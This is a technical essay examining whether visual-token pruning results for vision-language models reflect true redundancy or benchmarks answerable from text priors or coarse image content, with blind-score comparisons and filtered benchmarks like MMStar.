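# Do benchmarks that barely need the image make visual tokens look redundant?

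## What visual token pruning is and what a preserved score is taken to prove

Vision-language models are neural networks that take an image and a text prompt and write text in reply. For example, a user can give one a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total. The answer is written by a language model, which works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. Each token ordinarily stands for a word or part of a word, so the image has to be turned into tokens too. These visual tokens usually far outnumber the words of the question, and processing them takes much of the computation needed to produce an answer. Visual token pruning deletes some of them to make the model faster.

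Many papers report that removing half or even three quarters of the visual tokens barely lowers accuracy on standard benchmarks. Researchers often take this as proof that the removed tokens were redundant, meaning that the remaining tokens carry all the visual information the model needs. But accuracy would also barely drop if the model could guess the answers from the wording of the questions, or work them out from a rough impression of the scene.

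### How an image becomes tokens

A vision encoder cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector converts those vectors to the size that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them as part of its prompt.

Much of the research on pruning uses LLaVA, a family of open models. The original version, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single learned matrix as its projector. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the input resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder divides every image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which become 576 visual tokens regardless of how much detail the image contains. The later LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five such grids per image, for a maximum of 2,880 tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

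Qwen2-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, instead learns during training to merge four adjacent patches into one token. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that each token therefore holds more information, so deleting the same number may lose more.

The language model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token collect information from the tokens before it, giving each a numerical weight. The image comes before the question in the sequence, so the question's tokens can draw on the visual tokens but not the reverse. One layer takes roughly 4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm operations, where n is the number of tokens, d the length of each token's vector and m the width of the layer's feed-forward network. Removing tokens reduces every term.

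### FastV as the model case

The best-known pruning method is FastV, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, proposed after measuring where attention goes in LLaVA-1.5. After the first two layers, an average visual token received about 0.2% of the attention that an average token of the system prompt did, although the system prompt is boilerplate text with nothing in it about the picture. Chen and colleagues asked why a model should go on processing tokens that it hardly draws on. Their method needs no retraining and has two settings, a layer number K and a percentage R:

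1. Run the first K layers on all the tokens.
2. Rank the visual tokens by the attention each one receives from the last text token.
3. Delete the lowest-ranked R%.
4. Run the remaining layers on what is left, with the surviving tokens keeping their original positions.

Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as based on average attention from all other tokens, while Wen and colleagues and Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, describe it as based on attention from the last text token. Either way, the ranking assumes that attention indicates importance, which is doubtful. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) systematically deleted image tokens to measure what each contributed, and found that many with high attention weights did not matter to the flow of information into the text.

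With K = 2 and R = 50, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's average score on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 69.7, while its computation fell by about 45%. The pruning ratio, which is the share of visual tokens removed, was 50%. Retained accuracy, which is the pruned model's score divided by the same model's score with all its tokens, was 99.9%. Retained accuracy fell to 96% at a pruning ratio of 75% and to 79% at a ratio of 90%.

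The claim that FastV saves this much "without sacrificing performance" dates from March 2024 and concerns models of that time. Papers on newer methods use FastV as a baseline to beat, but the form of the experiment has lasted. *Don't Ask the LLM*, from October 2026, still keeps 192, 128 or 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, pruning 67%, 78% or 89% of them.

Other methods prune the encoder's output before it enters the language model. Merging combines tokens instead of deleting them, usually by averaging similar ones. Some methods do both. *Spectral Evolution-Guided Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes LLaVA-PruMerge as first dropping the tokens that receive little attention from the encoder's summary token, then merging by similarity.

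Retained accuracy is convenient but has two weaknesses. First, papers tend to average it over benchmarks, which can hide very different results. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2-VL-7B, with FastV at a pruning ratio of 75%, retained 83% of its accuracy on average, but 91% on GQA, which asks about everyday scenes, and 52% on OCRBench, which tests reading text. Second, a model given no image still gets some answers right, so retained accuracy doesn't start from zero. Floor-corrected retention subtracts that blind score first.

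### The inference from score to redundancy

Set out in full, the argument for redundancy runs like this:

1. The model's accuracy held up after the deletion.
2. The benchmark's questions need the information that the deleted tokens carried.
3. Therefore that information was also somewhere else, in the tokens that remained.

Papers on pruning measure accuracy and conclude that the deleted tokens were redundant. This conclusion holds only if the benchmark needs the deleted information, which the papers seldom say. Liao and colleagues trace the gap to the choice of tests, because the field judges pruning on benchmarks built for general perception and reasoning. Definitions can also hide this missing premise. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a review, defines visual token compression as a mapping to a smaller, "task-faithful" set of tokens, but whether the smaller set is faithful depends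 on what the task demands.

Chen and colleagues come close to supplying the missing premise when they explain their choice of OCR-VQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images. They chose it because they judged that it requires a thorough understanding of the image. They found that when pruning happens at a deep layer, the share of tokens deleted makes little difference, and took this as further proof that visual tokens are highly redundant at that depth. But the text tokens may already have collected the information they need from the visual tokens by then, which would also explain the result.

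Their own results also show that the effect of pruning depends heavily on the benchmark. In a variant with K = 0, FastV drops visual tokens at random before the language model starts. With 90% of them gone, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.7 on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, against 34.8 with every token in place. On Nocaps, a captioning benchmark, the score fell from 99.8 to 7, which is hard to explain if nine tenths of the tokens were redundant. Nocaps may exaggerate the loss of visual information, because captioning scores are sensitive to phrasing and the score on Flickr30k, the other captioning benchmark, fell only from 67.9 to 53.2. But the MMMU score hardly changes whatever happens to the tokens, so it isn't evidence for or against redundancy.

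### Four explanations of a preserved score

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, list three possible reasons accuracy survives the loss of visual tokens: redundancy in the visual representation, questions that need only coarse visual information, and regularities of language. Endo and colleagues consider another possibility, that the early layers move the information elsewhere before the tokens are pruned.

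Visual tokens can be truly redundant because neighbouring patches of sky or tablecloth look alike. They can also be redundant because every patch exchanges information with every other inside the encoder, so the token for one corner may hold something about the opposite corner. Lan and colleagues raise this as a caveat to their own experiments, because removing a token after the encoder may not fully remove the content of its patch.

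Early-layer information transfer was part of the original case for FastV. Chen and colleagues suggested that the shallow layers gather image features into a few "anchor" tokens outside the image, and they attributed this to redundancy in the visual signal. But information can be transferred without being redundant. A detail that appears in only one visual token could survive pruning if attention had already copied it to a token in the question.

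Such copying does occur. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) prevented the words generated by a 76-billion-parameter model from attending directly to the visual tokens. The model still named many of the objects in the picture, using information copied into the prompt's text tokens. But most of the copying happened in the middle layers and little in the early ones, so it is a weak explanation for scores that survive pruning after layer two or three. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested whether the last row of visual tokens stores information from the rest of the image, and found that cutting that row off from the rest had minimal effect.

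Coarse image content is whatever remains visible in a small or blurred version of the picture, such as the kind of scene and the large objects. If a benchmark asks only about these, almost any scattered set of tokens left after pruning is enough to answer. With language priors, a model can infer the answer without any visual tokens, from the question's wording, the answer options and its general knowledge.

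Each explanation predicts different results when an experimenter removes the image, shrinks it, or deletes the same tokens before the first layer instead of after the first few.

| Explanation | Image removed | Image shrunk | Same tokens deleted before the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True redundancy | Score falls | Score falls if the questions turn on detail | Score holds |
| Early-layer information transfer | Score falls | Score falls if the questions turn on detail | Score falls |
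| Coarse image content | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| Language priors | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds |

Removing the image therefore separates language priors from the other explanations, and deleting the tokens before the first layer does the same for transfer. Endo and colleagues made the second comparison. True redundancy and coarse content are harder to tell apart, since they give different results only when the image is shrunk and the questions are about detail. In a sense coarse content is redundancy relative to a benchmark, because the remaining tokens carry everything needed to answer that benchmark's questions. It is a mistake to extend the result to other questions.

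A benchmark also mixes different kinds of questions. Some may be answerable by guessing and others from a thumbnail, while a few need every patch. Pruning will therefore usually cause only part of the possible drop in score, and several explanations will each account for some of the result.

### One question, four ways to be right

Suppose a benchmark pairs a photograph of a kitchen, with a banana in a fruit bowl, with the question "What colour is the banana?" The banana covers 20 of the 576 visual tokens. A pruning method deletes 432 of the 576 tokens after layer two, and the model answers "yellow" with and without pruning.

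Perhaps five of the banana's tokens survived and each encodes the colour, or the encoder had already spread the colour to a token on the rim of the bowl. In either case the pruned tokens were truly redundant, and removing them before layer one would not have changed the answer.

Perhaps all 20 visual tokens were deleted, but only after the first two layers had copied "yellow" from them into the word "banana" in the question. Deleting them before layer one would have prevented this.

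Or the model may have only a vague impression of a yellow shape among fruit, and would give the same answer from a thumbnail of the kitchen. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from a small test with objects and characters the size of a single patch. When an object and its background differed in colour, wrong answers tended to name the background colour, so a yellow tablecloth might be enough to produce the same answer.

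Finally, bananas are usually yellow, and a model with no picture would probably say so.

Changing the picture or the question distinguishes some of these routes. If the banana in the photograph is green, the language prior gives the wrong answer, while the other three routes can still give the right one. If the question is about the brand on the banana's sticker, a thumbnail no longer helps. The original question allows all four routes, so a correct answer after pruning does not show which one the model took.

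### Why the explanation matters

Pruning visual tokens can make a model faster. Wen and colleagues timed LLaVA-NeXT on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Cutting 2,880 tokens to 320 with FastV reduced the running time from about 36 minutes to 18 and lowered the score from 86.5 to 78.3. Whether the speedup is worth the lower score depends on how well POPE represents what users will ask.

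The explanation for a preserved score also affects which method makes sense. If the deleted tokens are truly redundant, it is best to delete them before the first layer, where this saves the most computation. If early layers move the information into other tokens, pruning has to wait until those layers have run. Methods that rank tokens by attention inside the language model also need the complete table of attention weights, which Wen and colleagues note rules out Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention. If coarse content is enough, shrinking the picture may work as well as any pruning method. If language priors sustain the score, the benchmark gives no guidance on how many tokens to keep.

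Researchers who study the internals of these models also use preserved scores as evidence. Fan and colleagues report that about 40% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens carry no meaning specific to the image. Part of their case is strong, because they show that these tokens are nearly identical from one image to the next and they include a control. Deleting the larger group of these tokens raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. However, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* that pruning methods sometimes do as well or better when they keep tokens of this apparently empty kind.

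Fan and colleagues make a broader claim that relies more heavily on scores: the language model's own processing of visual tokens is redundant for most standard tasks. When they trained a version whose visual tokens could not exchange information inside the language model, its average on general benchmarks stayed at 58.7, but its score on locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. The unchanged general average may be due to the benchmarks as much as to the model.

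A preserved score is also hard to interpret when the questions do need the picture. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) first checked that the model needed the image. Qwen3-VL-4B named objects in photographs correctly 97.9% of the time with the image and 9.6% without it. To find out which tokens the model's answers depended on, they then replaced its internal vectors with those from a run on a different picture. Answers about object names depended directly on the visual tokens, while answers about spatial relations depended on the words of the question, which had picked up the visual information. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the model could fall back on the words and still answer correctly. Pruning is the same kind of intervention, so an unchanged score can show that a model is able to manage without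 the deleted tokens, but not whether it normally uses them.

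## Scores with the image removed, and benchmarks filtered to require it

The simplest way to test for language priors is to delete the image and run the benchmark again. *MMTok* (2025), which proposes a pruning method, reports this test for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. With none of its 576 visual tokens, the model kept an average of 63.2% of its accuracy over eight benchmarks. It kept 91% on the image questions in ScienceQA, a multiple-choice set on school science. A pruning method that keeps 95% of the accuracy on ScienceQA would therefore have preserved less than half of the accuracy the image added.

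### Ways of removing the image

The most direct way to measure a model's blind score, its score without the image, is to leave the visual tokens out of the input. Some models won't run without them, so *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, left the tokens out for most models but showed GeminiPro-Vision and CogVLM-Chat a plain grey picture. A grey or black picture still carries information, because a model that sees one can correctly report that there is no dog in it. An experimenter can also replace every visual token with the average token over many images. This keeps the input at its usual length and the vectors in their usual range, but the average may still resemble a typical photograph. Leaving the tokens out is the best match for studies of pruning, because it is equivalent to a pruning ratio of 100%.

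The wording of the prompt also affects scores with the image removed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and tested the commercial model GPT-5.1 with two prompts. One asked the question as usual, and the other said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, the usual prompt did better in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that with the usual prompt the model describes an imaginary image, and in doing so uses cues in the question that it does not use when asked to guess. They did not examine the model's internals, so this is conjecture. But the difference in scores means that asking for a guess can make a benchmark look more dependent on its images than it is. Pruning removes visual tokens without telling the model, so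 the usual prompt is the fairer comparison. The Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) keeps the usual prompt.

Refusals can push a text-only score below chance. In the MMStar paper's text-only tests, GPT-4 Turbo got 10.1% on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark where random guessing gets 24.3%. On the same questions, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 26.8% and Qwen1.5-72B's from 8.8% to 40.7%. The examples mainly made the models refuse less often and use the expected format more often. A text-only score of 10% therefore doesn't show that a benchmark needs its images.

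The scoring rule has a similar effect on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. *MMTok* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "No" to every POPE question without visual tokens. Pruning papers often score POPE by F1, which gives no credit for a correct "no", so the model's score without the image was 0. Plain accuracy would have given the same answers about 50%, because half of the correct answers are "no".

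A vision-language model without an image can perform differently from the language model it was built from. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, its underlying language model, on text-only exam questions, and LLaVA consistently did worse. A vision-language model's score without images can therefore understate how much of a benchmark can be answered from the text alone. On visual benchmarks, however, the MMStar paper found that LLaVA-1.5-7B did better than Vicuna without images, averaging 36.7% to Vicuna's 32.7%. LLaVA had probably learned from its training on image questions what such questions and their answers tend to look like.

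### Blind scores from VQA to current models

Researchers knew about this problem before today's models existed. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models trained on VQA v1, an early collection of questions about pictures, could often answer from the question alone. VQA v2, released in 2017, matched each question with two similar images that had different answers, so a model that ignored the image could not be right about both.

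The problem returned when developers began to build on large language models, which contain far more general knowledge. In 2024, the MMStar paper gave 22 language models the questions from six multimodal benchmarks without the images. Some questions needed only general knowledge, such as one about the capital of Nebraska. Others contained their own answer, such as one about the shape of a "round dirt circle". For 57.2% of ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of questions in AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, at least six of the eight strongest models gave the right answer. If the models had been guessing independently among four options, this would have happened on less than 1% of questions. *Cambrian-1* (2024) compared models with vision switched on and off, and sorted benchmarks into four groups: general, knowledge, text and charts, and "vision-centric".

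Scores without images have since risen. On AI2D, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.7%, while *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) reports 59.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that five recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 29.9%.

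Part of the reason may be that language models learn about the visual world from text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different kinds of text and then connected them to a vision encoder. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing or text rich in visual description did particularly well on vision-centric questions. Better language models may therefore have both better vision and higher blind scores, which makes an old model's blind score a poor baseline for a new one.

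Yuan and colleagues also measured how many individual questions models could answer without the images. They collected eight answers per question from each of the five models and removed questions that the models answered correctly more than half the time on average, or more than 80% of the time for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 (40.7%) of the 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks.

The strongest models show the same pattern. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini on six benchmarks, three general and three medical or biological. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On a version of MMMU-Pro with four answer options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% without them. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so it could account for about half of the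 score without images.

Asadi and colleagues' most extreme case was ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the benchmark's public training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, the model beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it had no X-rays to interpret, it must have learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. A model can also learn such regularities by accident if a benchmark's questions leak into its training data. Consistent with this, just naming a dataset in the prompt significantly raised accuracy without images.

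The image matters much more in some subjects than in others. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains. On 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models was also right without the image. That figure is harder to interpret, because if five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

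### Blind scores on the benchmarks that pruning papers use

The table below gives scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that pruning papers use most. The AI2D scores come from the MMStar paper, and all others come from *MMTok*. The two papers overlap on MMBench and ScienceQA, where their scores without the image differ by less than one point.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Chance | Blind score | Full score | Blind score as share of full |
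|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Short free answer | No fixed level | 37.7 | 61.9 | 61% |
| MMBench | Multiple choice | 0 | 19.3 | 64.7 | 30% |
| MME | Yes or no | About 1,050 points | 971 points | 1,862 points | 52% |
| POPE (F1) | Yes or no | About 50 | 44.6 | 85.9 | 52% |
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 24.2 | 63.5 | 69.5 | 91% |
| TextVQA | Short free answer | Near 0 | 41.7 | 58.2 | 72% |
| AI2D | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 88% |

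The chance levels for the multiple-choice benchmarks come from the MMStar paper. Its figure for ScienceQA looks low, since many ScienceQA questions have only two or three options. The levels for MME and POPE are the scores their rules would give a model that answers by flipping a coin. MME asks two questions about each image and adds the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images with both answers correct, so coin flipping would earn about 75 points on each of its 14 subtasks.

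ScienceQA and AI2D provide little evidence about pruning in this model, because the whole image adds only six or seven points. The same is true of MMMU. Chen and colleagues found that deleting 90% of the visual tokens at random barely changed LLaVA-1.5's MMMU score. This is because the images add little to that score, which the MMStar paper reports as 34.4% with them and 29.9% without.

MMBench repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time, which makes lucky guesses rare. LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 70% of its MMBench score without the image, so if a pruned model still does well on MMBench, language priors can explain only a small part of the result.

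On MME and POPE, the blind model scores slightly below random guessing. A model that tends to answer "no" would produce this result, because F1 on POPE gives no credit for a correct "no", and on MME, where the answer to one of the two questions about each image is "yes", such a model seldom gets both right. A model can still get half of the full score without the image, so a retained accuracy of 90% means less on these benchmarks than on MMBench.

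The TextVQA score is surprising because the benchmark tests whether a model can read text in photographs, and here the model wasn't given the photographs. It could probably still answer some questions because LLaVA's usual TextVQA prompt includes words that a separate text-recognition program extracted from the image. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) warns that such text makes a model less dependent on the visual tokens that survive pruning. TextVQA results from two papers that test the same model and pruning method therefore aren't comparable if only one paper included the extracted words.

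### Free answers and multiple choice

Singla and colleagues tried to separate the information in a question's wording from the information in the image. They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. One was a harder version of the original question that depended more on the image. For two others, the model first broke the task into smaller questions about what is visible, all at once for one and in a conversation for the other. For the fourth, it saw only the image, so it couldn't reuse the original wording. Since all four questions concern the same image, differences in accuracy between them come from the questions.

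Eleven models answered the new questions and the original ones, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. All eleven did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74.3% to 35.9%.

Singla and colleagues then withheld the images from six of the open models. On the original questions, these models had scored 40–69% with the image but scored only 5–9% without it. Their scores without the image were about as low on the new questions, at 1.5–9.4%. Singla and colleagues did not run the commercial models without images, partly because of the cost, so the result doesn't extend to the kind of models Asadi and colleagues tested.

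These blind scores are surprisingly low, given that the images and original questions came from benchmarks such as ScienceQA, AI2D and GQA. The way the questions were selected may partly explain this, but the answer format probably matters more. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models could score 5–9% only if they mostly had to write their own answers or declined to answer.

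Answer options help a blind model in ways besides lucky guessing. If a question about an unseen animal offers four species, the rest of the question may make two of them implausible. The model then needs only a vague idea of the answer, whereas without options it would have to name the species. Some options are informative even without the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* tests for this by showing models the image and the options but no question, because earlier research had found that language models can do well from the options alone.

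A free-answer format doesn't guarantee a low blind score, because a question without options can still have few plausible answers. GQA gives no answer options, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 37.7% on it without images. Many GQA questions call for a yes or no, a colour or a common object, so a model that has learned the usual answers can guess well.

The reference answers in Singla and colleagues' benchmark are also a problem. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the questions it had written from the image alone, compared with 12–22% for the other three sets. Singla and colleagues interpret this as a sign of difficulty. It also means that Gemini often could not answer its own questions correctly, and a question based on a misreading of the image may have no good answer. The problem is reduced because the reviewers agreed with one another on 98% of judgments and the final scores use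 their corrections. Still, the low accuracy on this set is weaker evidence about vision than the difference between scores with and without images on the original questions.

### Floor-corrected retention

Retained accuracy counts from zero, whereas floor-corrected retention counts from the blind score:

floor-corrected retention = (pruned score − blind score) / (full score − blind score)

It is 100% when pruning does not lower the score and 0% when the pruned model scores the same as a model without the image. It can be negative if the remaining tokens make the model score lower than it would with no image.

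Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL-7B on GQA show how much the correction can matter. The model scored 62.3 with all its tokens and 52.3 after FastV removed 88.89% of them, so it retained 84% of its accuracy. Liao and colleagues did not measure a blind score, but the model's score of 38.2 at a pruning ratio of 99% can stand in for one. On that basis, the image added 62.3 − 38.2 = 24.1 points, of which 52.3 − 38.2 = 14.1 remained after pruning, so floor-corrected retention is about 59%. At a pruning ratio of 75%, where the model scored 57.0, the correction lowers retention from 91% to 78%. Liao and colleagues report only the scores, and the corrected figures come from applying the formula to them.

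The stand-in is imperfect because 1% of the tokens can still carry some information. If the true blind score were 30, floor-corrected retention at the higher pruning ratio would be 69% instead of 59%. But the stand-in score of 38.2 is probably close to the true blind score, since LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 37.7 on GQA with no tokens.

The correction also changes the averages that papers report. Across the eight benchmarks in *MMTok*, LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 63.2% of its accuracy with no visual tokens. An average retained accuracy of 90% would therefore mean that the model kept 73% of the accuracy the image adds.

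When the image adds little, small differences in score become large differences in floor-corrected retention. On ScienceQA, the image adds six points to LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, so a one-point change moves retention by 17 percentage points. The formula also assumes that a pruned model uses the text exactly as a blind model does. This may be wrong, because Asadi and colleagues' comparison of prompts suggests that a model can get more out of the text when the prompt implies that an image is present than when it tells the model to guess. A pruned model still has some visual tokens, so language priors may contribute more to its score than the blind score indicates.

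### How filtered benchmarks remove text-only answers

Benchmark designers can try to lower the blind score instead of correcting for it. MMStar began with 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks, including MMBench, ScienceQA, AI2D and MMMU. Eight language models answered them without images, and the designers kept the 11,607 questions that at most two models got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these, checking that each one needed its image. The final set has 250 questions in each of six areas, from coarse perception to mathematics.

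If eight models guessed at random among four options, three or more would be right on about a third of questions, so the filter also discarded questions that did need the image. Losing those questions makes the benchmark smaller but no easier to answer without the image. On the finished set, the 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, where chance is 24.6%. Refusals again account for the lowest scores. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, scored highest, and the designers think it refused less often than the others.

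*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* also introduced two measures. One, multimodal gain, is a model's score with images minus its score without them. This difference is also the denominator of floor-corrected retention. On MMStar it was 43.6 points for GPT-4V at high resolution and 10.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The LLaVA figure overstates how much the images helped, because the model's score without them was below chance. Its score with images, 30.3%, was only 5.7 points above random guessing.

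Multimodal leakage is a vision-language model's score without images minus the score of its underlying language model, or zero if the difference is negative. It is meant to detect test questions that leaked into multimodal training, but learning to answer in the right format can also raise the score without images. Sphinx-X-MoE averaged 43.7% without images over the six source benchmarks, about 14 points more than its language model, Mixtral. Giving Mixtral two worked examples raised its average from 29.5% to 38.7% and reduced the gap to five points. The same change reduces the gap for Monkey-Chat from 14 points to four. Showing the language model how to respond therefore removes most of the apparent leakage, and leaked questions may explain the rest.

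MMMU-Pro applies a similar filter to MMMU by removing questions that text-only models could answer. It also has a version with up to ten options per question, which lowers the score from guessing, and one that places the question inside the image. The filter is less effective for newer models. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models scored 45–50% on the four-option version without seeing the images. They argue that any public benchmark eventually enters training data, so one that required images when it was published may stop requiring them.

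Their own solution, B-Clean, filters a benchmark again for the models being compared, removing every question that at least one of them answers correctly without the image. For those three models, this left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. Much of the loss is due to luck, since three models guessing among four options would remove 58% of the questions.

Filtering on wrong answers also makes a benchmark harder than a random sample of questions that need their images. After B-Clean, GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% with the images present, which is below chance. The filter had kept only questions the model got wrong from the text alone, so the model now had to use the image to overcome misleading text. MMStar's filter will have had a similar but weaker effect, because it used other models' answers.

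NaturalBench, a 2024 benchmark, extends the paired-image approach of VQA v2. Each item has two images and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. A model that relies on language priors and ignores the images gives the same answer for both, so it can never get the whole item right. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would get all four combinations right about 6% of the time. Pairing doesn't depend on which models the designers tested, so it should last longer than a filter. But it doesn't ensure that a question needs detail, because a thumbnail is enough to tell the images apart if they differ in something large.

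Designers can also write questions whose text gives few clues to the answer. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 tasks of the kind that young children can do, such as following a line through a tangle or finding a matching shape. About two thirds require a free-form answer. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

### Whether pruning costs more on filtered benchmarks

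If language priors help to preserve scores after pruning, the same method should lower scores more on a benchmark that excludes questions answerable from the text alone. Liao and colleagues' results appear to confirm this. With FastV at a pruning ratio of 75%, Qwen2-VL-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 73.7 on MMBench, keeping 93% of its original value, and from 57.1 to 44.6 on MMStar, keeping 78%. The other three pruning methods they tested, VisionZip, PruMerge+ and DART, kept 90–92% on MMBench and 83–84% on MMStar.

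Language priors are a poor explanation for this gap, however, because MMBench already has a low blind score. If FastV's scores at a pruning ratio of 99% again stand in for blind scores, the floors are 23.9 on MMBench and 26.1 on MMStar. Correcting for these floors widens the gap, with retention at 91% on MMBench and 60% on MMStar. The pruned model got most of what it needed for MMBench from the remaining visual tokens, and something other than the absence of questions answerable from text alone makes MMStar more sensitive.

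AI2D is a better test because its blind score is high. *When Text Matters* (2026) compares six pruning methods on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B at a pruning ratio of 70%. On average, they kept 92% of the model's full score on AI2D and 85% on MMStar. The paper gives no blind scores for this model, but Gupta and Gandelsman's scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 59.3 on AI2D and 26.6 on MMStar, can serve as estimates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is similar in size and has almost the same full score on AI2D (84.5 against 84.6). When these blind scores are subtracted from both the pruned and full scores, average retention is 73% on AI2D and 75% on MMStar, so AI2D's advantage disappears. AI2D seemed more tolerant of pruning because a larger share of its score did not depend on the image.

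This estimate uses another model's blind scores as floors, and different floors would change it somewhat. If LLaVA-OneVision's blind score on AI2D were 50, retention on that benchmark would be 80%. Language priors would still account for much of the original difference.

Difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation for the difference between MMBench and MMStar. After questions answerable from text alone were filtered out, MMStar's remaining questions were sorted into four difficulty levels by running 16 vision-language models on them. The final selection covers a range of levels, but most questions were meant to demand advanced abilities. With all its visual tokens, Qwen2-VL-7B accordingly scores 22 points lower on MMStar than on MMBench. When a model can barely answer a question with all its tokens, losing a little information can change the answer, whether or not the question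 has a strong language prior.

MMStar's questions also depend more on detail than their subject areas might suggest. GPT-4V scored 46.1% on it at low resolution and 57.1% at high resolution, where the model receives more image tokens. Its score rose from 32.8% to 51.4% on fine-grained perception, and even on coarse perception it rose from 62.0% to 76.6%. Fewer tokens should therefore lower scores on MMStar even if its designers had not filtered out the questions that models can answer without the image.

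## Scores when the image is blurred, covered or edited

Removing the image shows whether a benchmark needs it at all, but not how much of its detail the benchmark needs. A model may be unable to tell whether a photograph contains a bus without the image, yet answer correctly from a blurred copy. To measure how much detail is needed, an experimenter has to damage the image in steps, or alter one part of it, and see when the answers change.

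In *VisualDeltas* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% as image resolution fell from 100% to 40%. It then dropped to 56.5% at 20% resolution and 33.4% at 10%, which is close to guessing. These questions need an image, but a pruning method could discard all the detail lost between full and 40% resolution without affecting the score.

### Deleted tokens and covered pictures

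Lan and colleagues first tested a crude form of pruning on 300 questions from POPE, randomly deleting 25%, 50% or 75% of the visual tokens just before the language model received them. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as more tokens were deleted for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, but even at 75% the loss was only about 3%. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, showed no steady decline and did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with all of them present. Those small gains may be due to chance, since 3% of 300 questions is only nine answers.

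They then damaged the image itself before the encoder processed it, and tested seven open models on POPE, MME and A-OKVQA (questions about photographs that require everyday knowledge). They blacked out either the top half of the picture or the top half and the bottom-left quarter. In other tests, they mixed the picture with random noise, which they call blur. For the "no image" condition, they used a completely black picture. The table shows their results averaged over the seven models.

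| Condition | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 96% | 85% | 85% |
| Half covered in black | 87% | 75% | 78% |
| Three quarters covered in black | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| 50% noise | 89% | 74% | 79% |
| 75% noise | 67% | 68% | 76% |
| Completely black image | 51% | 46% | 53% |

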